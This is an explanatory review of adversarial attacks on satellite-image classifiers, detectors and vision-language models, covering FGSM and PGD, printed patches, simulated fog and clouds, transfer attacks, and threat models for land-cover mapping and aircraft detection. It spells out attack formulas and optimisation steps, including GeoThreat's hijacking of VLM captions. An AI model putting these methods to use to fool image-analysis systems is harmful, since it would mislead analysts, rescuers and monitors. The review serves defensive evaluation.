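# Adversarial robustness of satellite-image models, and whether data augmentation or explanation methods improve it

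## Satellite-image models, adversarial examples and explanation maps

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Neural networks that sort satellite and aerial images into categories such as forest, river or airport often have little of it, so a change too small for a person to notice can switch the label. One remedy, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked images. Another, data augmentation, adds altered copies or mixtures of ordinary training images. Other methods use explanation maps, which mark the parts of an image that led to a decision, to steer training or detect attacked inputs. Papers report gains for all of these methods, but it is harder to establish whether the gains from augmentation and explanation maps hold up against an attacker who knows the defence.

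### What the models do with overhead images

Scene classification gives one label to a whole image, object detection draws a box around each object, such as an aircraft or ship, and segmentation labels every pixel. Detection and segmentation give more spatial detail, but Huang and Hu (2026) note in *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* that they typically need far more annotated data and computing power. Attack research began with classification, and Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) started with it in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* because most existing literature on attacks dealt with it.

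A satellite scene is usually much too large for a classifier to process at once. A single IKONOS satellite image can span 11.3 km at sub-metre resolution. Software therefore cuts the scene into tiles and classifies them one by one. Helber, Bischke and colleagues (2017), in *EuroSAT*, slid a 64×64-pixel window over each scene and compared the labels for the same spot on two dates. Changed labels showed where industrial buildings had been demolished near Shanghai and where forest had been cleared near Villamontes in Bolivia. An attacker who can flip one of the two labels can therefore fake or hide a clearing.

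Overhead images also lack the foreground and background of ordinary photographs, because the camera looks almost straight down from a fairly constant distance. They have no natural "up" either, so an airport turned by 90 degrees still makes an ordinary picture of an airport. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2016) point out in *AID* that objects in the same type of scene appear at different sizes and orientations. Haze, season and sun angle shift the colours. The satellite returns every few days, so an attacker who alters something on the ground has to fool a series of different images of it.

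The European Sentinel-2 satellites record 13 spectral bands, from visible light to short-wave infrared, while a phone camera records only red, green and blue. Hyperspectral instruments record hundreds of narrow bands. Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwaves and measures what returns, so it works at night and through cloud, and lidar measures heights with laser pulses. An attacker's options with all of these sensors differ from those with a photograph. For example, Czaja and colleagues observe that the materials on the ground may limit which spectral signatures an attacker can produce.

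### EuroSAT and AID

Two collections of labelled images recur in this field.

| | EuroSAT | AID |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 27,000 | 10,000 |
| Size in pixels | 64×64 | 600×600 |
| Classes | 10 | 30 |
| Images per class | 2,000–3,000 | 220–420 |
| Ground covered by one pixel | 10 m | about 0.5 to 8 m |
| Source | Sentinel-2, 13 bands (also an RGB version) | Google Earth, RGB |
| Clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 | 98.57% (RGB) | 94.38% |

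Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Both figures come from Helber and colleagues. They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained on ordinary photographs, and trained it further on 80% of each dataset.

A EuroSAT patch covers 640 m by 640 m, and a house takes up a pixel or two. The classes are therefore broad: annual crop, permanent crop, pasture, forest, herbaceous vegetation, highway, residential, industrial, river, and sea/lake. On clean images, the network sometimes confuses the farming classes or mistakes a highway for a river, as a person might at that resolution.

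AID requires finer distinctions than EuroSAT because Xia and colleagues deliberately included classes that resemble each other. Stadiums and playgrounds, for example, may both contain a sports field and differ mainly in whether there are stands around it. AID images are also much larger, with 1,080,000 values in an RGB image compared with 12,288 in a EuroSAT patch. An attacker can therefore adjust about 88 times as many values, provided the model takes the image at full size.

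*Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (2022), a benchmark study, notes that AID has no fixed split between training and test images, so it uses its own. Two papers may therefore report AID accuracies on different test images, and a one-point gap between them means little. The amount of training data matters even more. On EuroSAT, a ResNet-50 without pretraining on photographs scored 75.06% when Helber and colleagues trained it on 10% of the images, and 96.43% when they trained it on 80%.

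### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found that deliberate changes do far more harm than random noise. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after random noise had made them almost unreadable to people. When the changes were deliberate and about a sixteenth as large, the networks they were computed for got none right.

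Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Most later work instead sets a limit on how much the attacker may change any pixel value, called the perturbation budget (ε), and looks for the most damaging change within that limit.

Digital images usually store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers usually write ε as a fraction of 255. With ε = 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because the result must remain a valid image. A colour pixel has three such values, and the attacker may change each of them separately, in every pixel at once.

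Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit image already discards detail that fine. This argument supports only tiny budgets. A budget of 8/255 is eight times larger and is justified by what people can see. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, judged that changes of up to 16/255 in ordinary photographs look like slight noise, if anyone notices them at all.

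### FGSM, BIM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs, also introduced the simplest attack in common use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value went up a little. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero). Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas FGSM keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. In the example above, the value of 120 goes to 128 if its gradient is positive and to 112 if it is negative.

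One step is crude, because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide by the time every pixel has moved the full distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes a new gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The subscript t counts the steps, and α is the step size, normally smaller than ε. Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. Suppose α is 2/255 and the gradient stays positive. After four steps, the pixel value has risen from 120 to 128. A fifth step would raise it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128.

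The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues uses the same update and starts from the original image. They set α to 1/255 and chose the number of steps by a rule of thumb that gives ten steps for ε = 8/255. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and a careful tester runs it several times from different points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images, which were handwritten digits and tiny photographs. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but this has not been proven.

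All three formulas need the gradient, and computing it requires access to the model's weights. An attack that uses this access is called a white-box attack, and one made without it is called a black-box attack. An attacker without access can still compute adversarial examples on their own model and use them against the target, which is called a transfer attack. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples transferred even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. In their tests on six small digit classifiers, examples made for one classifier caused errors on another in 2% to 87% of cases, depending on the pair.

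Attackers can also want different things. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one.

### How a class activation map works

An explanation map shows how much each part of an image contributed to a model's decision. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the class activation map (CAM), one of many methods for computing explanation maps. CAM has the advantage that its arithmetic can be inspected.

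It applies to networks with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse grids, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each location. The network averages or sums every grid into a single number, multiplies each number by a weight for the class in question, and adds the results to get the class score. A final function called softmax turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. A CAM applies the same weights one stage earlier, before the grids collapse into single numbers:

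M_c(i, j) = Σₖ wₖᶜ · fₖ(i, j)

fₖ(i, j) is the strength of pattern k at row i and column j, and wₖᶜ is the weight of that pattern for class c. Take a network with only two patterns and a grid of four cells, and let the weights for "river" be 2 and −1:

| Cell | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | River map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 2·3 − 0 = 6 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 2·1 − 1 = 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
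| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The network computes the river score as 2·4 − 1·4 = 4, which equals the sum of the map. (If the network averages its grids instead of summing them, the score and the average of the map are both 1.) The top left corner raised the score most, and the bottom row lowered it. Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. If the weights for "highway" are −1 and 1, the same grids give −3, 0, 2 and 1, which add up to 0. This is lower than the river score, so the model answers "river".

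The match is exact only because Zhou and colleagues set the bias, a constant that networks often add to each score, to zero. They also had to remove layers from some well-known networks to give them the final layers the method needs, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points. The maps are coarse, 14×14 cells in two of their networks, and software enlarges them to the size of the image.

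Because the river map adds up to the river score, an attack that lowers the score has to change the map somewhere. But the map can also change while the score stays the same. For example, swapping the 6 and the −2 above moves the credit from the top left corner of the image to the bottom left, and the score is still 4.

### The first attacks on satellite images

Czaja and colleagues described their 2018 paper as, to their knowledge, the first study of adversarial examples for satellite images in the visible spectrum. They digitally pasted an opaque square, 30 to 50 m on a side, into the centre of each scene rather than making small changes to each pixel, because they reasoned that nobody can subtly repaint kilometres of land. Their white-box, targeted attacks covered 66 locations with at least eight images each, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. A 50 m square designed on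 one image per location produced the intended label in 19.2% of cases. When the square was designed on four images, the rate rose to 53.1%, and 67.3% of the labels were wrong, including the intended ones.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*, also claimed to be the first to study the problem. They applied FGSM and BIM to three aerial and satellite datasets and found that the network tended to mislabel attacked images as classes it already treated as similar. BIM fooled a ResNet-50 on about 86% of the images in the smallest dataset and on 14% and 16% in the two larger ones, but had little effect on a second network, InceptionV1. That contrast is hard to interpret because the paper gives no value for ε and counts an attack as successful only if the model was more than 70% confident both before and after it. The published counts also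 match the stated rates only if the attacked images include the training set, on which the ResNet-50 models were 100% accurate.

Huang and Hu describe how the models have since moved from convolutional networks to vision transformers, and then to large models pretrained on millions of images, some of them paired with text. They still list EuroSAT and AID among the benchmarks, and they include adversarial robustness among the subjects that earlier reviews covered only partly or left out.

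## Deciding what an attacker can change

Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. It depends on the attacker as much as on the model. In *AirflowAttack*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) ran one attack against five models that match infrared images to text. The attack changed 12.9% of the models' answers on average with a perturbation budget of 20/255, and 59.7% with a budget of 200/255.

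In security research, a threat model describes what an attacker wants, what they know about the target and what they can alter. For satellite images, deciding what the attacker can alter takes the most thought, because the data pass through many machines before a classifier receives them.

### From the ground to the analyst

In principle, an attacker could interfere at each step between the scene and the model. In ordinary optical imaging, sunlight reflects off the scene and crosses the atmosphere to the sensor. The satellite sends the recorded data to a ground station, where software corrects and archives them. The analyst's software then cuts the image into tiles and resizes them for the model.

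| Point in the chain | What an attacker could alter | Access they need | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Paint, printed sheets, covers, decoys | The site itself, before the satellite passes | Another viewing angle or date, radar, a site visit |
| Atmosphere | Smoke, artificial fog, hot air | Equipment on site and suitable weather | Weather records, radar, the next pass |
| Sensor | Glare from a strong light, false calibration | A line of sight to the satellite, or control of it | Saturated pixels, images of known test sites, other satellites |
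| Downlink and processing | Any pixel value, or the whole image | A place in the data link or on a server | Digital signatures, reprocessing of the raw data |
| Archive | Stored images, dates, locations | Permission to overwrite files | Checksums, copies held elsewhere |
| Model input | Pixel values after tiling and resizing | The analyst's system, or the right to submit images | Logs, a second run from the archived original |

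An attacker can change objects on the ground without computer access, but the change has to remain effective despite haze, limited resolution, compression and resizing. Changing the model's input directly avoids these problems, but the difficulty is getting access to it.

The means of detection differ too. A digital signature is a code computed from a file, and it stops matching if anyone alters even one value afterwards. An analyst who checks the signature will therefore detect a change of 1/255 as reliably as a crude forgery. The check cannot detect anything done before signing, so an unaltered image of a disguised aircraft would still pass.

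Papers do not always test an attack at the point where they say it would happen. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, describe an attacker who adds noise between the capture of an image and its processing, for example during transmission. Their experiment altered files from a public dataset and did not include transmission. This is normal practice, but it measures how the altered pixels affect a model and does not show whether an attacker could alter them in transit.

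### Small digital changes

FGSM, BIM and PGD all assume that the attacker can set every pixel value, within the budget, in the exact image the model will receive. This is the easiest setting to test because it requires only a dataset and a computer. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) doubt that many real attackers have such full access to the images. They therefore consider digital attacks mainly useful for producing training examples for a defence.

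An attacker who can rewrite the file could instead replace it with last month's image, taken before the aircraft arrived. A barely visible perturbation is therefore worth making only if somebody will look at the picture, or compare it with another, and would notice a cruder forgery.

An attacker who supplies the image fits the assumption well. Someone who sends an insurer drone photographs of storm damage can alter them before any signature exists. The model's operator then receives exactly the file the sender intended, and no check on the transmission will reveal the change.

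### Patches on the ground

A patch attack changes a small area of the image as much as the attacker likes and leaves the rest alone. The perturbation budget does not describe this, so the threat model has to specify the patch's size and position instead. Czaja and colleagues pasted square patches into images digitally, while Du and colleagues printed theirs and photographed them from above.

Du and colleagues attacked a car detector that they made by further training YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on overhead pictures of cars. The detector gives each box it draws an objectness score between 0 and 1, which is its confidence that the box contains an object. They counted a car as detected if the score was at least 0.5. They assumed a white-box attack, which is realistic if the operator uses open-source software and is otherwise the worst case for the defender.

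They tried two designs. One was a sheet of 1,189 by 841 mm, the size of an A0 poster, for the roof of the car. The other consisted of three strips, each 3.2 m by 20 cm, laid on the ground around three sides of the car, so that a driver could park inside the pattern without touching the vehicle. A computer adjusted the colours of each patch P to make the following sum as small as possible:

L(P) = max(S) + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

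S is the set of objectness scores in the image, so the first term lowers the highest score. The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and total variation (TV) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The weights δ and γ set how much these two penalties count. During the optimisation, the software also varied the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast at random and added artificial rain, snow and fog, because the attacker cannot know what the conditions will be when the image is taken.

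The tests took place in a side street, seen from a tenth floor 40 m up, and in a car park, seen from a drone at 60 m. Without patches, the detector gave the cars in the car park scores above 0.9. In the published example, two of them scored 0.315 and 0.396 with a sheet on the roof. A car in the street went from 0.914 to 0.288 with strips around it, and the detector would have missed all three cars.

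These results come from physical tests, but not from satellite images. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, the roof sheet would cover about four pixels by three, and the strips would be narrower than a pixel. In a Sentinel-2 image, the sheet would fill about 1% of one pixel. Du and colleagues also tailored the patches to the test sites, optimising them on 780 overhead photographs of the street and 500 of the car park before testing them in the same two places.

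In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared the same two designs, and a version with strips on only two sides, in simulation and outdoors. In simulation, the three strips worked best, lowering objectness scores by 85.51% on average. Outdoors, the roof sheet worked better, reducing the objectness score to between 0.197 and 0.343 of its value without the sheet. Woo and Lee attribute this to the sheet being more consistently visible. They also found that adding artificial weather during optimisation did not necessarily produce a better patch.

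The reversal matters because a defender who ran only digital tests would have mistaken the wrong patch for the main danger. Few experiments can settle such questions. *CBA* (2023), a paper on patterns placed in the background of a target, described physical attacks on aerial detection as scarce but more practical than digital ones.

### Fog, cloud and heat

An attacker can disguise changes to an image as weather. Analysts are used to haze, so a hazy image arouses less suspicion than one with coloured noise or a bright square in it. Four recent attacks use this idea, but all four have only been simulated.

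Ordinary weather causes some errors even without an attack. Sun and colleagues tested a network that marks the pixels of whatever object stands out in an image. Adding normal synthetic clouds lowered its F-measure from 0.9049 to 0.8253. This score has a maximum of 1 and falls when the network misses pixels or marks the wrong ones. Their attack starts from such a cloud and adjusts it to cause more errors, while keeping the cloud layer within about 8/255 of its starting values.

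FogFool, an attack described in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), does something similar to scene classifiers. It generates a fog mask from Perlin noise, which computer graphics uses for smoke and clouds, blends it into the image, and then adjusts the mask in 20 small steps along the gradient. On two datasets of aerial scenes, the adjusted fog changed 96.79% and 99.96% of the answers that had been correct. With unadjusted fog of the same density, most models kept over 90% of their accuracy on the original images.

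Zhuang and colleagues set no perturbation budget, but their settings imply one. With their default density, a pixel's new value is

x_adv = 0.4 · x + 0.48 · C + 0.12

where x is the original value and C the fog mask, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel value of 120 out of 255 can therefore end up anywhere between 79 and 201, a far wider range than a budget of 8/255 allows. Most of this range is plain fog, which the models tolerate fairly well. The 20 steps can move each value of the mask by about 20/255, and hence the image by about 10/255. So the part that does most of the damage is roughly as large as an ordinary pixel attack, on a scene whose contrast the fog has cut to 40%.

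FogFool's fog pattern is also very fine. The smoothing that makes the fog look natural extends over only a pixel or two, which is less than a metre of ground in one of the two datasets. Nobody can control the density of real fog at that scale. Despite the word "physically" in the paper's title, FogFool is a digital attack that resembles weather, and the attacker must be able to edit the image file.

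Fog does have an advantage as a transfer attack. Zhuang and colleagues computed fog on three networks and tried it on five others. On the larger dataset it succeeded in 83.74% of cases, compared with 76.25% for the best of seven pixel attacks. On the smaller one it led by only 51.58% to 50.60%, and that lead came from two older networks, while the best pixel attack did better on the other three. The comparison also favours fog somewhat, because it counts errors that plain fog would have caused anyway as successes.

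*From Clouds to Hallucinations* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CloudWeb, an attack on a system that answers questions about an image in two stages. A retriever finds written descriptions that match the image, and a model that handles both images and text then uses them to answer. The attacker changes only the image, by adding clouds, but needs a copy of the retriever beforehand to choose them. CloudWeb adjusts only five properties of the clouds: severity, opacity, haze, edge softness and the random pattern.

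Han and colleagues tested 700 queries and counted how often a text about weather appeared among the top five results. With the retriever GeoRSCLIP, optimised clouds raised the rate from 0.71% to 43.29%, while unoptimised clouds of the same type raised it to 16.43%. The effect varied greatly between the five retrievers, and the attack reached only 8.57% with RemoteCLIP. Among the 303 queries where the attack on GeoRSCLIP succeeded, the worst affected model, Qwen2.5-VL, gave 172 answers that newly referred to weather, or about a quarter of all 700 queries.

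A text about clouds could be considered a reasonable match for an image with clouds in it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their artefacts can remain visible, and the rate fell to 8% when they made the clouds much more transparent. The more serious harm is the loss of the relevant text. In one example, the question was whether an area had flooded. Before the attack, the top result described two cars in a river, and afterwards it described sunlight on potholes. Although the evidence of a flood was gone, Han and colleagues count this case as a failed attack because no text about weather appeared.

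Su and colleagues simulated hot, turbulent air in infrared images. They computed a single pattern on one model and added it to every image, so an attacker doesn't need access to the target model or the particular image in advance. At their standard budget of 100/255, which is far larger than pixel attacks usually use, the pattern changed 48.5% of answers on average across five models. Simulated stripes like those from a faulty sensor changed 37.0% under the same limit, so much of the damage doesn't require a carefully computed pattern. Making the pattern resemble hot air did not measurably affect the success rate in a smaller test (47.9% with the resemblance, 48.0% without). Su and colleagues state that nobody has yet shown the attack to work with real heat sources.

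### Whether the threat is real

Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer (2021), in *Demotivate Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing*, argue that adversarial attacks are not a real threat to most uses of overhead images. They say that, unlike a self-driving car, which has to react at once and can kill someone, a land-cover map is neither produced in real time nor critical to safety, and that an attacker would also have to make large physical changes. They start from this argument without testing it, and their experiments examine whether defences against attacks bring other benefits.

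The argument about physical size is strong for coarse images. With 10 m pixels, even a 50 m square of the kind Czaja and colleagues simulated covers only five pixels by five, and it would be hard to hide from people nearby. The argument is weaker for detectors that work on fine detail, where the attacker needs to disguise one object rather than a landscape. An A0 sheet on a car roof is a small physical change. But the printed patches were photographed from 60 m at most and have not been shown to work from orbit.

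Extra time helps only if someone uses it to examine the image. Suppose an agency has far more images than its analysts can review, and lets a model choose which ones they see. If the model misses an aircraft, no analyst opens that image, even if weeks are available. After an earthquake or a flood, by contrast, rescuers decide within hours where to go, and the image may be all they have.

Some people may also gain from errors in applications described as "not critical to safety". Military reconnaissance has opponents by definition. Treaty monitoring is slow, but the inspected state controls the site, can find out when many satellites pass overhead, and can practise on images of its own territory. A civilian example is a landowner who has cleared protected forest and would benefit from a map that still shows trees. These are arguments from motive and opportunity, and the experiments above do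 not show that anyone has attempted such an attack.

Digital tampering requires no physical changes, and Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues do not address it. Signatures and checksums can stop much of it with little effort, so they are a better first defence than a more robust model. They do not stop a dishonest image supplier or an intruder who alters the data before it is signed. Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues are probably right about most mapping that uses images from an official archive. Their claim is limited to most cases, and it does not cover work in which someone wants the model to fail and controls either the site or the image file.

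### Two specifications

This section uses two invented but ordinary examples. A land-cover mapper uses a published classifier to check whether protected plots are still forest, and an analyst uses a detector to find aircraft on foreign airfields.

| | Land-cover mapper | Aircraft analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Sentinel-2, 10 m pixels, checksums verified | Commercial satellite, 30 cm pixels, signed files |
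| Attacker | Landowner who has cleared one hectare | Armed force that runs the airfield |
| Goal | The label "forest" for the plot | No box around a real aircraft, or a box around a decoy |
| Knowledge | Full, because the weights are public | Unknown, so assume full knowledge as the worst case |
| Can alter | The cleared ground, across several satellite passes | Aircraft surfaces and the ground beside them, before a known pass |
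| Cannot alter | Neighbouring land, the file | The satellite, the file |
| Main test | Large changes to the cleared pixels only, repeated across dates | Printed patches photographed from above at several sun angles, then reduced to 30 cm pixels |
| Figure to report | Share of clearings missed, disguised and undisguised | Share of aircraft found, and number of false alarms |

Neither specification requires testing with a perturbation budget of 8/255 across the whole image. Both users should add that test if they start accepting files they cannot verify.

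In the mapper's case, a one-hectare clearing covers 10 by 10 pixels, or 2.4% of a EuroSAT patch. The landowner can change those 100 pixels by far more than 8/255, within the colours that soil, plants or netting can produce, but cannot change the other 3,996. Testing a model against small changes across the whole patch therefore doesn't establish that it withstands large changes to this small area. A classifier that gives one label to the whole patch may well label it forest when 97.6% of it is forest, so the landowner may not need to disguise the clearing at all. The mapper therefore also has to count how many undisguised clearings the model misses.

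The analyst's targets cover more pixels. An aircraft 15 m long spans about 50, enough for a patch to carry a pattern. Simulation can narrow down the patch designs with little effort, but Woo and Lee's reversal is a reason to print several of them, not only the one that does best in simulation. The test should report how many aircraft the detector finds at the threshold the analyst uses. If a patch lowers a score from 0.914 to 0.55, the average reduction of 40% looks alarming, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still finds the aircraft.

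## How badly undefended models fail, and why

Undefended classifiers usually label about 90% or more of clean overhead images correctly. An attacker who has the model's weights can reduce that accuracy to nearly zero with small changes to the pixels, and changes computed on one network often fool others. Most of the measurements come from three comparisons, published in 2022, 2023 and 2026. They use different attacks and different limits on how much the pixels can change, so their figures can't be combined into a single ranking.

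### When the attacker has the weights

Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, trained 23 classifiers on half of AID and tested them on the other half. Nineteen were convolutional networks, and four were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on the others. The harshest test was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Every classifier's accuracy fell below 0.05%, which is at most two of the 5,000 test images classified correctly.

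The same models look much more robust under milder attacks. Mei and colleagues ran FGSM at three strengths, which they call small, middle and large. Most classifiers kept an accuracy above 50% at the small strength, but most fell below 30% as the strength grew. The labels alone do not allow a comparison with a budget such as 8/255.

The white-box rankings in Mei and colleagues' study only partly support their conclusion that transformers withstand attacks better than convolutional networks. The two ViT models, which follow the original transformer design for images, rank first and second under the weakest FGSM attack. They also lead under C&W, which searches for a small change that makes a wrong class outscore the right one. But no transformer ranks in the top five under ten-step PGD or the two stronger FGSM attacks. AutoAttack leaves every model with too little accuracy to rank.

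Resistance to bad weather is also a poor guide to adversarial robustness. Swin-T, a transformer that compares patches within small windows, ranked first on images with simulated fog, rain and snow but was not in the top five under PGD attack. Larger networks were as easy to attack as smaller ones from the same family when the attacker had the weights.

### When the attacker has a different model

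In a transfer attack, the attacker computes changes to an image on their own model and uses them against the target model. In Mei and colleagues' tests on AID, changes computed on a ResNet-50 worked well on other ResNets, but changes computed on convolutional networks transferred poorly to transformers, and vice versa. Lightweight networks were the easiest to fool directly, and changes computed on them transferred less well than those from other models.

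Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, designed an attack specifically for transfer. Ordinary attacks work on a network's final scores, and the layers just before those scores differ a great deal from one network to the next. The early layers, which respond to edges, colours and fine patterns, resemble each other much more. Their Mixup-Attack therefore proceeds as follows:

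1. It averages ten training images from ten different classes into a blend that belongs to no class. (A variant, Mixcut-Attack, stitches together ten strips instead.)
2. It runs the blend and the image under attack through the surrogate and records the output of an early layer for both.
3. It changes the image so that its early-layer output moves towards that of the blend, while also raising the ordinary loss a little.
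4. It repeats this for five steps, and each step also follows the accumulated direction of the earlier ones.

Targeting the early layer makes the attack much more effective. On UCM, a collection of 2,100 aerial images in 21 classes, Xu and Ghamisi computed attacks on a ResNet-18 and tried them on Inception-v3. Inception-v3 misclassified 31.71% of the images when the attack only raised the ordinary loss. Adding the early-layer target raised this to 64.57%, and accumulating directions raised it to 70.86%. These rates include images that Inception-v3 gets wrong without an attack, which make up under 4% of the total.

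They then saved one set of attacked images, made with Mixcut-Attack on a ResNet-18, and tested 16 networks on it. The table gives the accuracy of six of them, in per cent.

| Network | UCM, clean | UCM, attacked | AID, clean | AID, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (the surrogate) | 95.90 | 2.95 | 94.76 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.76 | 25.52 | 92.68 | 6.20 |
| DenseNet-201 | 97.33 | 26.38 | 96.30 | 9.60 |
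| AlexNet | 90.28 | 30.86 | 89.74 | 18.26 |
| RegNetX-8GF | 97.14 | 40.76 | 96.22 | 19.24 |
| Inception-v3 | 96.28 | 24.86 | 92.98 | 23.48 |

The perturbation budget behind these figures is uncertain because Xu and Ghamisi give both ε and the step size as 1 without stating the scale of the pixel values. If the scale runs from 0 to 255, five steps change no value by more than 5, which would fit their remark that the attacked images look very similar to the originals.

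They also conclude that deeper networks generally resist transferred attacks better. The AID column gives little support for this, since AlexNet, with eight layers, kept almost twice the accuracy of DenseNet-201, which has 201. Similarity to the surrogate seems to matter more, as ResNet-50, a close relative of the surrogate, did worst of the other 15 networks. All 16 networks are convolutional, so the table doesn't show how a transformer would have done.

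### Segmentation and detection

Xu and Ghamisi ran the same kind of test on 14 segmentation networks. They measured the mean F1 score, which is 100% when a network finds all the pixels of every class and mislabels none. On aerial images of the German town of Vaihingen, the score of the widely used U-Net fell from 83.61% to 16.09%. On satellite images of Zurich, it fell less, from 80.78% to 56.58%.

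ContextNet had the smallest drop on Vaihingen, from 81.17% to 47.80%, and Xu and Ghamisi suggest that networks that use context from the whole image resist attacks better. But PSPNet also pools information from the whole image, and it fell from 83.11% to 21.43% on Vaihingen, though it lost only 12 points on Zurich. Each test set has only five large images, so a ranking of architectures based on them is unreliable.

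Mei and colleagues trained 20 detectors and tested them with printed attack patterns on a 1:400 scale scene with 18 aircraft. Without a pattern, the detectors' average confidence in the aircraft ranged from 0.710 to 0.999. The most damaging pattern came from CBA, an attack that fills the background around the aircraft. When the attacker computed this pattern on YOLOv5n, a small detector, seven other detectors found none of the aircraft. The average confidence of a detector built on a Swin transformer fell from 0.998 to 0.029, so the newer architecture gave no protection. YOLOv5m kept the highest average confidence, 0.391.

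The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. A CBA pattern computed on the older YOLOv2 lowered YOLOv5m's score only from 0.904 to 0.892. Mei and colleagues suspect that an attack can defeat a weak detector without finding anything that would also work against a strong one. A defender who tests with a single weak surrogate will therefore underestimate the danger. CBA is the group's own attack, and some of the results come from its earlier papers, so independent replication would be valuable.

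### Large vision-language models

In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker can make a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describe a scene the attacker chooses. In one example, models given a picture of a residential area describe a car park.

GeoThreat is a targeted transfer attack. It needs a second image that shows the desired scene, but it does not use the model it is meant to fool. Its surrogates are five versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns an image into one summary vector and a set of vectors for its patches. GeoThreat changes the image so that its summary vector approaches that of the second image. It then selects the half of the patches that contribute most to this shift and moves their vectors towards those of matching patches in the second image. The attack takes 300 steps of 1/255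 with ε = 16/255, twice the 8/255 budget in the earlier example.

Fu and colleagues paired 500 images from UCM and SIRI-WHU, another collection of overhead scenes. A language model scored how similar each attacked image's caption was to the same system's caption of the target image, and a score above 0.5 counted as success. The success rate on clean images was 0% throughout.

| Model | Kind | Success, UCM image with SIRI-WHU target | Success, SIRI-WHU image with UCM target |
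|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | General, open | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General, open | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | General, open | 73.2% | 80.8% |
| GeoChat | Remote sensing | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| TeoChat | Remote sensing | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | General, commercial | 50.0% | 70.6% |

These rates probably understate how often the attack makes a caption wrong, because a wrong caption that does not resemble the target counts as a failed attack.

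Specialisation in overhead images offered little protection. GeoChat and TeoChat did slightly better than most of the general open models at captioning, but Fu and colleagues found them more vulnerable than the general models when the task was to choose a scene category for AID images. A likely reason for the high rates is that the models use related image encoders. Models of this type typically process an image with a ready-made encoder, often one from the CLIP family, before passing the result to a language model. An attack computed on CLIP may therefore be much closer to a white-box attack than its black-box label suggests.

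Combining several surrogates also helps the attacker. AttackVLM, an older and simpler method, succeeded against InstructBLIP in 5.8% to 22.0% of the first set of pairs when it used a single CLIP encoder, and in 42.0% when it used all five. Much of GeoThreat's strength comes from general techniques like this. Without its special method for selecting and matching patches, it still succeeded against GPT-5-mini in 42.6% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the full version and 29.6% for the best rival.

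The 2019 to 2022 results for convolutional networks are therefore best treated as historical, though nothing tested since has removed the problem. Transformers are somewhat more robust when the attacker works from a convolutional surrogate, but they lose most of that advantage when the attacker has their weights or a similar encoder. GPT-5-mini is the small version of a 2025 model, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems of late 2026. GeoChat and TeoChat are conversational systems, so we cannot tell from their failures how a large encoder pretrained on satellite images would behave inside an ordinary classifier.

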